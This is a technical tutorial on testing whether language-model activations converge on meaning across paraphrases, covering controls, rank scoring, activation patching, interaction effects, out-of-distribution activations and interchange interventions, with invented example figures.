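Suppose one of the questions is "Which US state has the highest population?" The table lists the prompts to compare with it and their word overlap (Jaccard similarity) with the original.

| Prompt | Relation to the original | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most populous American state. | paraphrase | 0.18 |
| Name the least populous American state. | changed meaning, in the paraphrase's wording | 0.18 |
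| Which US state has the lowest population? | changed meaning, in the original wording | 0.75 |
| Name the most populous African country. | another question in the paraphrase's template | 0.08 |
| Name the composer of Swan Lake. | unrelated | 0.08 |

Every prompt then ends with the same line, "Answer:", so the last token is always the same.

The most important control is "Name the least populous American state." It is as long as the paraphrase and shares as many words with the original question, so neither length nor word overlap can make the paraphrase look closer. "Which US state has the lowest population?" is a harder control because it shares three times as many words with the original as the paraphrase does. The paraphrase can be closer to the original than this control only if meaning affects similarity more than wording does.

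The causal test compares answers, so each question needs a definite answer under both meanings. "What is the lowest mountain in France?" would be a poor choice because it has no definite answer. The replacement word should have the same number of tokens as the original.

Two baselines can be run on the same prompts. The first is a copy of the model with random weights, which shows how much of the result comes from the tokens and the architecture alone. The second is the average of the trained model's input embeddings for each prompt, which shows how much comes from individual words. For example, "highest" may already be closer to "most" than to "least" in those embeddings. If this second baseline does as well as a middle layer, the comparison gives no evidence that the model has combined the words into a meaning.

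### Scoring by rank

For each original prompt, the researcher checks whether the paraphrase or the control has the higher cosine similarity to it. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the paraphrase is more similar, with ties counting as half, so chance is 50%. Each of the four wordings serves as the original for the other three, which gives 12 comparisons per question and 6,000 in total for each type of control.

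Suppose the paraphrases have an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals at layer 16 of 32, and the controls give these invented results:

| Control | Average cosine with the original | Paraphrase closer, trained model | Paraphrase closer, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning, paraphrase's wording | 0.92 | 78% | 50% |
| Changed meaning, original wording | 0.96 | 31% | 3% |
| Another question, paraphrase's template | 0.89 | 95% | 68% |
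| Unrelated | 0.85 | 99% | 69% |

The comparisons support a weaker claim of convergence than the average of 0.94 alone would suggest. Meaning affects the activations, because the paraphrase is closer to the original than a control prompt with equal length and word overlap in 78% of cases. But wording usually matters more, since changing "highest" to "lowest" moves the activation less than rewording the question does in 69% of cases. The 99% result for unrelated prompts adds little, because the untrained model already reaches 69%.

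A ranking has two advantages over an average. Applying an increasing function to the cosines doesn't change the ranking, so their narrow range doesn't matter. And when the paraphrase and the control share a template, a large coordinate that responds to the template affects both cosines about equally. But in a ranking, a paraphrase that is closer by 0.0001 counts as much as one that is closer by 0.1, so the results should also include the typical difference.

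### Resampling questions and fixing the layer

The 6,000 comparisons are not independent, because a question that is easy in one wording is often easy in the others. If the 12 results for a question have an average correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 6,000 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 920. The 95% interval around 78% is then about 75% to 81%, compared with 77% to 79% if every comparison were treated as independent.

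To get the right interval, the researcher resamples whole questions, as for RSA, and keeps all 12 comparisons for each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, do the same in a study of patching. They resample each pair of prompts together with the same pair in swapped roles, and leave out any case with fewer than 20 of these units. If many of the 500 questions come from a few templates, the researcher resamples whole templates instead.

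A researcher can choose the layer using 100 questions and report the score for the other 400. Searching over all layers instead requires a correction like the one by Gröger and colleagues. For a ranking, the researcher repeatedly swaps the labels "paraphrase" and "control" at random for each question, using the same swaps at every layer, and records the highest score across layers each time.

### Patching from two donors

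The comparisons so far describe only the activations. Activation patching tests whether later layers process them in the same way. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls the run that supplies an activation the "donor" and the run that receives it the "recipient".

A patch can reveal only the effects of differences between donor and recipient. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model represents the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it represents the language. The model may recall the fact the same way in both languages. Patching from a paraphrase is like patching from the Italian prompt, and patching from a prompt with a changed meaning is like patching from the Louvre prompt.

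The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on "Which US state has the highest population?" and record z, the log-odds of "California" over "Wyoming".
2. Run it again with the activation at a chosen layer and token replaced by the one from "Name the most populous American state."
3. Run it once more with the activation from "Name the least populous American state."
4. Express each change in z as a fraction of the gap between the original prompt and the changed-meaning prompt:

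transfer = (z before the patch − z after the patch) / (z for the original prompt − z for the changed-meaning prompt)

Suppose z is 6 for the original prompt and −4 for the changed-meaning prompt. If the paraphrase's activation lowers z to 5.7, the transfer is 0.03. If the changed-meaning activation lowers it to −1, the transfer is 0.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of normalization and notes that a difference in log-odds is often more informative than the probability of one token. But log-odds ignore all other tokens, so the researcher should also measure the KL divergence between the full output distributions before and after the patch.

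Convergence predicts that the paraphrase leaves the answer unchanged and the changed-meaning prompt moves it. The results could also look like this:

| Transfer from the paraphrase | Transfer from the changed-meaning prompt | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.70 | The activation affects the answer, and the two wordings have nearly the same effect. |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | The test is uninformative at this layer and token. |
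| 0.55 | 0.75 | The two wordings are not interchangeable here, or any activation from a different wording disrupts the answer. |

The small transfer from the paraphrase is evidence of convergence only if the changed-meaning prompt produces a large one. If the model doesn't use a token's activation at some layer, patching it leaves the answer unchanged whatever the donor prompt, even "Name the composer of Swan Lake." This is likely at the last token in early layers. In the active and passive sentence experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, patching the last token became effective only in later layers. In the last layers, any swap transfers the donor's output, so the most informative layers are those where the changed-meaning prompt first has a clear effect.

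The model must also answer both versions of the question correctly, or there is no gap to transfer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) keeps only pairs in which the log-odds favour the right answer by more than 1. With this filter, the conclusion applies only to questions the model can answer.

Convergence predicts no change, but a statistically insignificant change is not enough to support it, because a small study could easily miss a real change. The researcher should decide in advance the largest transfer that would count as negligible, for example 0.10, and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. The average absolute transfer needs the same check, because positive and negative changes can cancel in an ordinary average.

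Patching in activations from additional donor prompts helps rule out other explanations. An unrelated prompt shows how much any foreign activation disrupts the answer. A prompt with the same answer but a different meaning, such as "Which US state contains Los Angeles?", tests whether the activation already holds only the answer. If the model still answers "California" with that donor, the two paraphrases may have converged on the answer rather than the meaning.

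*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to incorrect replies. It inserts activations from correct runs into incorrect ones, and also inserts activations from other incorrect runs of the same prompt to test whether any change of activation would have the same effect. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports a noise control with Llama 3.1 8B in which the success rate of a patch fell from 100% to 20.7% as noise replaced the direction of the inserted activation. Because patches sometimes succeeded even with noise, a patch's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline.

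### Why both donors should have the same wording

The output after a patch depends on the inserted activation and on the rest of the recipient's run, and the two can interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this interaction. Let Y(a, b) be the output of a run on prompt a with one activation from prompt b. Then

interaction = Y(a, a) − Y(b, a) − Y(a, b) + Y(b, b)

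In the example, Y(a, a) is 6, Y(b, b) is −4 and Y(a, b) is −1. Suppose the reverse patch, from the original prompt into the changed-meaning prompt, raises z from −4 to 0. The interaction is then 6 − 0 + 1 − 4 = 3, which equals the difference between the effects in the two directions, 7 and 4. A study should therefore report both effects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the patched component's output differs between the prompts, how far the rest of the network's contribution differs, and a bound on the curvature of the later computation. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are nearly identical. They ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of patching in each direction. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but at 0.51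 on a name-completion task whose prompts differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on the name-completion task was 0.15.

A paraphrase differs from the original question in many words, so the changed-meaning donor should too. Patching from "Which US state has the lowest population?" would probably change the activations much less than patching from the paraphrase, making the comparison unfair. "Name the least populous American state" is a better donor because its wording is about as far from the original as the paraphrase's is.

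### Paraphrases that get different answers

Suppose 240 of the 3,000 paraphrase pairs lead to different answers. To find which part of the difference between the activations is responsible for the different answers, the researcher divides these pairs into two halves, keeping all pairs from the same question together. The researcher uses one half to find the layer and direction and the other to test them.

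Patching from one wording into the other at each layer shows where the difference starts to change the answer. By Liu and Chu's linear approximation, replacing the whole activation changes the log-odds between the two answers by about w · δ, where δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the log-odds. Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient at the midpoint between the two activations, which makes the approximation more accurate than a gradient at either end. Replacing only the component along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of approximately

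(w · d)(d · δ)

A natural candidate for d is the average difference between activations for commands, such as "Name the ...", and activations for questions. Suppose both activations have length 100, their difference δ has length 20, and the component of δ along d is 4. If w · d is 0.5, replacing this component changes the log-odds by 2.0. If replacing the whole activation changes them by 2.5, the direction accounts for 80% of the effect but only 4% of the squared distance. Removing the difference along d raises the cosine between the two activations only from 0.980 to 0.981, which would be easy to overlook.

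Changes along the direction should have about the same effect on the held-out pairs, and changes of equal size in random directions should have almost none. Liu and Chu removed the entire difference between two wordings, so their experiment did not show which direction mattered.

### What patching can miss

Unequal prompt lengths are the most practical problem, because it isn't clear which tokens in the two wordings correspond. Requiring the same tokens and positions reduces the number of usable pairs. Scott and colleagues began with 190 pairs of sentences containing a word with unrelated senses. After they also required clearly different predictions, only 66 to 86 pairs remained, depending on the model.

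Ending every prompt with the same instruction avoids most of this problem, because the instruction's tokens correspond one to one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails* instead inserts activations from any position in a run with written reasoning into the last position of a run that answers directly. This requires no token matching, but it creates many more patches to test, so the search needs its own correction for multiple comparisons.

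When two prompts have equal length, patching every token at one layer is uninformative. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that doing so reproduces the donor's output exactly, because the later layers then use only the donor's activations. A paraphrase that gets the right answer would pass this test even if its activations had nothing in common with the original's.

Patching fewer tokens creates a mixture that no actual prompt produces, and it can have effects of its own. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching two words at a middle layer changed the output by about 120% of the difference between the prompts. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar overshoot after exchanging activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. With the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 12, the base model's score fell to −0.48, below the fine-tuned model's own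 score of −0.04. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore used a direct patch of the target prompt's activation, rather than an ordinary run on that prompt, as the reference for their fitted maps.

A patch may leave the output unchanged even when the patched token holds the relevant information, because other tokens may hold it too. If later layers can read "highest" from either the last token or the question itself, changing one of them may have no effect. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of an unchanged output, which is that the information was elsewhere, but this doesn't rule out its also being at the patched token. Other components can also compensate for a change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of a lost contribution, so the measured effect was only about 30% of the original one.

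Patching tokens in combination can reveal such copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the effect of patching each part of a sentence alone, and how much it adds when patched together with one other part of the same layer. They choose the better of the two on training pairs and report its effect on test pairs. For the population question, this could mean patching the last token together with the word "highest".

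The effects of single patches don't predict the effects of combining them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small reduced the correct answer's advantage by 3.68, less than replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task did.

### Activations outside the normal range

An activation copied whole from another prompt is one the model does produce, though in a different context. Changing only part of an activation can create one that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the disc's centre and therefore outside it. They also found that three common intervention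 methods moved language model activations away from those that occur naturally.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from normal activations, in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to separate them automatically. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from normal activations exceeds 2, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect. This rule doesn't check whether the patch works through an unusual pathway. The distance threshold also has to depend on the number of coordinates, because an ordinary activation with 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates has a distance of about 64.

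Liu and Chen tested whether distance can identify pernicious cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to interventions, and Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successes depended on them. Distance from the nearest normal activation identified those successes poorly. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", its AUROC was below 0.5 in every model, so successes that depended on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were.

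Liu and Chen's better detector limits each unit in the later layers to the range of values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's advantage disappears. In the unmodified models, none of the successful patches of a whole activation relied on units outside their normal range by this measure. But the detector misses nearly all unusual combinations of normal values. When they planted pathways that used such combinations, it caught at most 2.6% of the resulting false successes. Patching whole activations is therefore safer, but it can still produce false successes.

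### Directions that activate dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a further risk of patching a single direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for questions and −1 for commands, but later layers do not use it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for every prompt. Replacing the whole activation of a command, (−1, 0), with that of a question, (1, 0), does not change the answer.

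Now suppose a researcher replaces only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The command's activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has naturally, and the answer changes. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the difference between questions and commands to choose its answer.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to change the output. One was in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect the problem mainly inside feed-forward blocks, whose output weights map many directions to zero, and less in the activations between layers.

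Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition can therefore reject good explanations. Wu and colleagues also attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two-coordinate example is simple algebra, so the disagreement is about which cases should be called illusions and how common they are.

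Later work supports part of each position. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole activations in 14 models. Just before the output, standard DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation on almost all tasks. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. If θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output layer reads, the largest possible effect of one direction is

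½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole activation. This is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and 3 times at about 78 degrees. Training the direction to match the effect of the natural change, instead of maximizing the probability of the new answer, removed most of the excess. That agrees with Wu and colleagues that the training method matters, but it also confirms that a large effect is not evidence of a better explanation.

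Liu and Chen found that the danger depends on the task. When easily detectable hidden pathways were present, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them, compared with at most 7% on a singular-or-plural task in GPT-2, where the natural signal was stronger. In unmodified models, ordinary DAS hardly ever relied on units outside their normal range. A version that could not use the most obvious directions showed signs of such reliance in about 30% of its successes on the singular-or-plural task in Qwen2.5-7B.

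A paraphrase study that reports the effect of a learned direction should also report the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same layer and token. If the direction has a much larger effect, the excess probably comes from how the researchers found the direction.

### Interchange interventions

Many papers use "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. In its narrower sense, the term means starting with an explicit hypothesis about the variables a model computes, then testing whether exchanging one of them has the predicted effect.

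For the population questions, the hypothesis could have two variables, the region and whether the question asks for the highest or lowest value. Suppose the recipient is "Which US state has the highest population?" and the donor is "Name the least populous African country." Exchanging only the second variable should change the answer to "Wyoming". This is neither the recipient's answer, "California", nor the donor's, "Seychelles", so copying the donor's answer can't produce it. Patching the whole activation can't provide this kind of evidence.

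If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that encode the variable, the new activation is

h_new = h_recipient + P Pᵀ (h_donor − h_recipient)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer after the intervention. To test convergence, the researcher finds P using 300 questions in two of the wordings, then tests it on the other 200 questions in the other two. If accuracy is 86% when donor and recipient have the same wording and 83% when their wordings differ, the model represents the variable in nearly the same way for both wordings. If the second figure were 40%, the representation would depend on the wording, even if the cosine were high.

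The accuracy depends on how flexible the search for P is. Liu and Chen cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. Using only a few linear directions and testing on new questions reduces the risk of a spurious alignment, and the same number of random directions provides a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that accuracy can hide an excessive effect, because it depends only on which answer ranks first. The researcher should also report the change in log-odds.

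The same comparison can identify which components respond to meaning. For each attention head, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures the extent to which patching the head restores the right answer and how well its outputs group prompts by concept regardless of format. Using paraphrases instead of different formats would show whether the heads that restore the answer when patched also produce similar outputs across wordings.

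### Which evidence each claim needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding more from a patch than it supports. If changing some components changes the output, then changing them is sufficient, but changing other components might have the same effect, and the model might not need any particular one. The table applies this caution to claims about paraphrases. Every test needs intervals computed by resampling questions, and the conclusions apply only to the kinds of question and wording studied.

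| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases are nearer than chance. | They have higher similarity than randomly matched prompts of the same length. |
| Their similarity reflects more than shared words. | They are nearer than changed-meaning prompts with equal length and word overlap, more often than in an untrained model or in averaged token vectors. |
| Meaning counts for more than wording. | They are nearer than changed-meaning prompts in the original wording in well over half of comparisons. |
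| Questions have the same relations to one another in both wordings. | CKA or RSA within one topic exceeds its null baseline, and shared words, length and outliers don't explain the result. |
| An activation affects the answer. | Patching it from a changed-meaning prompt moves the output towards that prompt's answer, and unrelated donors don't have the same effect. |
| Two wordings have the same effect at one layer and token. | The paraphrase's activation causes a negligible change, with an upper limit set in advance, while the changed-meaning activation causes a large one. |
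| They converge on a meaning and not only on an answer. | In addition, an activation from a different question with the same answer does change the output. |
| A particular direction makes paraphrases get different answers. | On new pairs, removing the difference along it closes most of the gap between the answers, random directions don't, and its effect is not much larger than that of the whole activation. |
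| The model uses the two wordings interchangeably. | It gives the same answers to both without intervention, and exchanging individual variables produces the predicted answers about as often across wordings as within one, on new questions and new wordings. |
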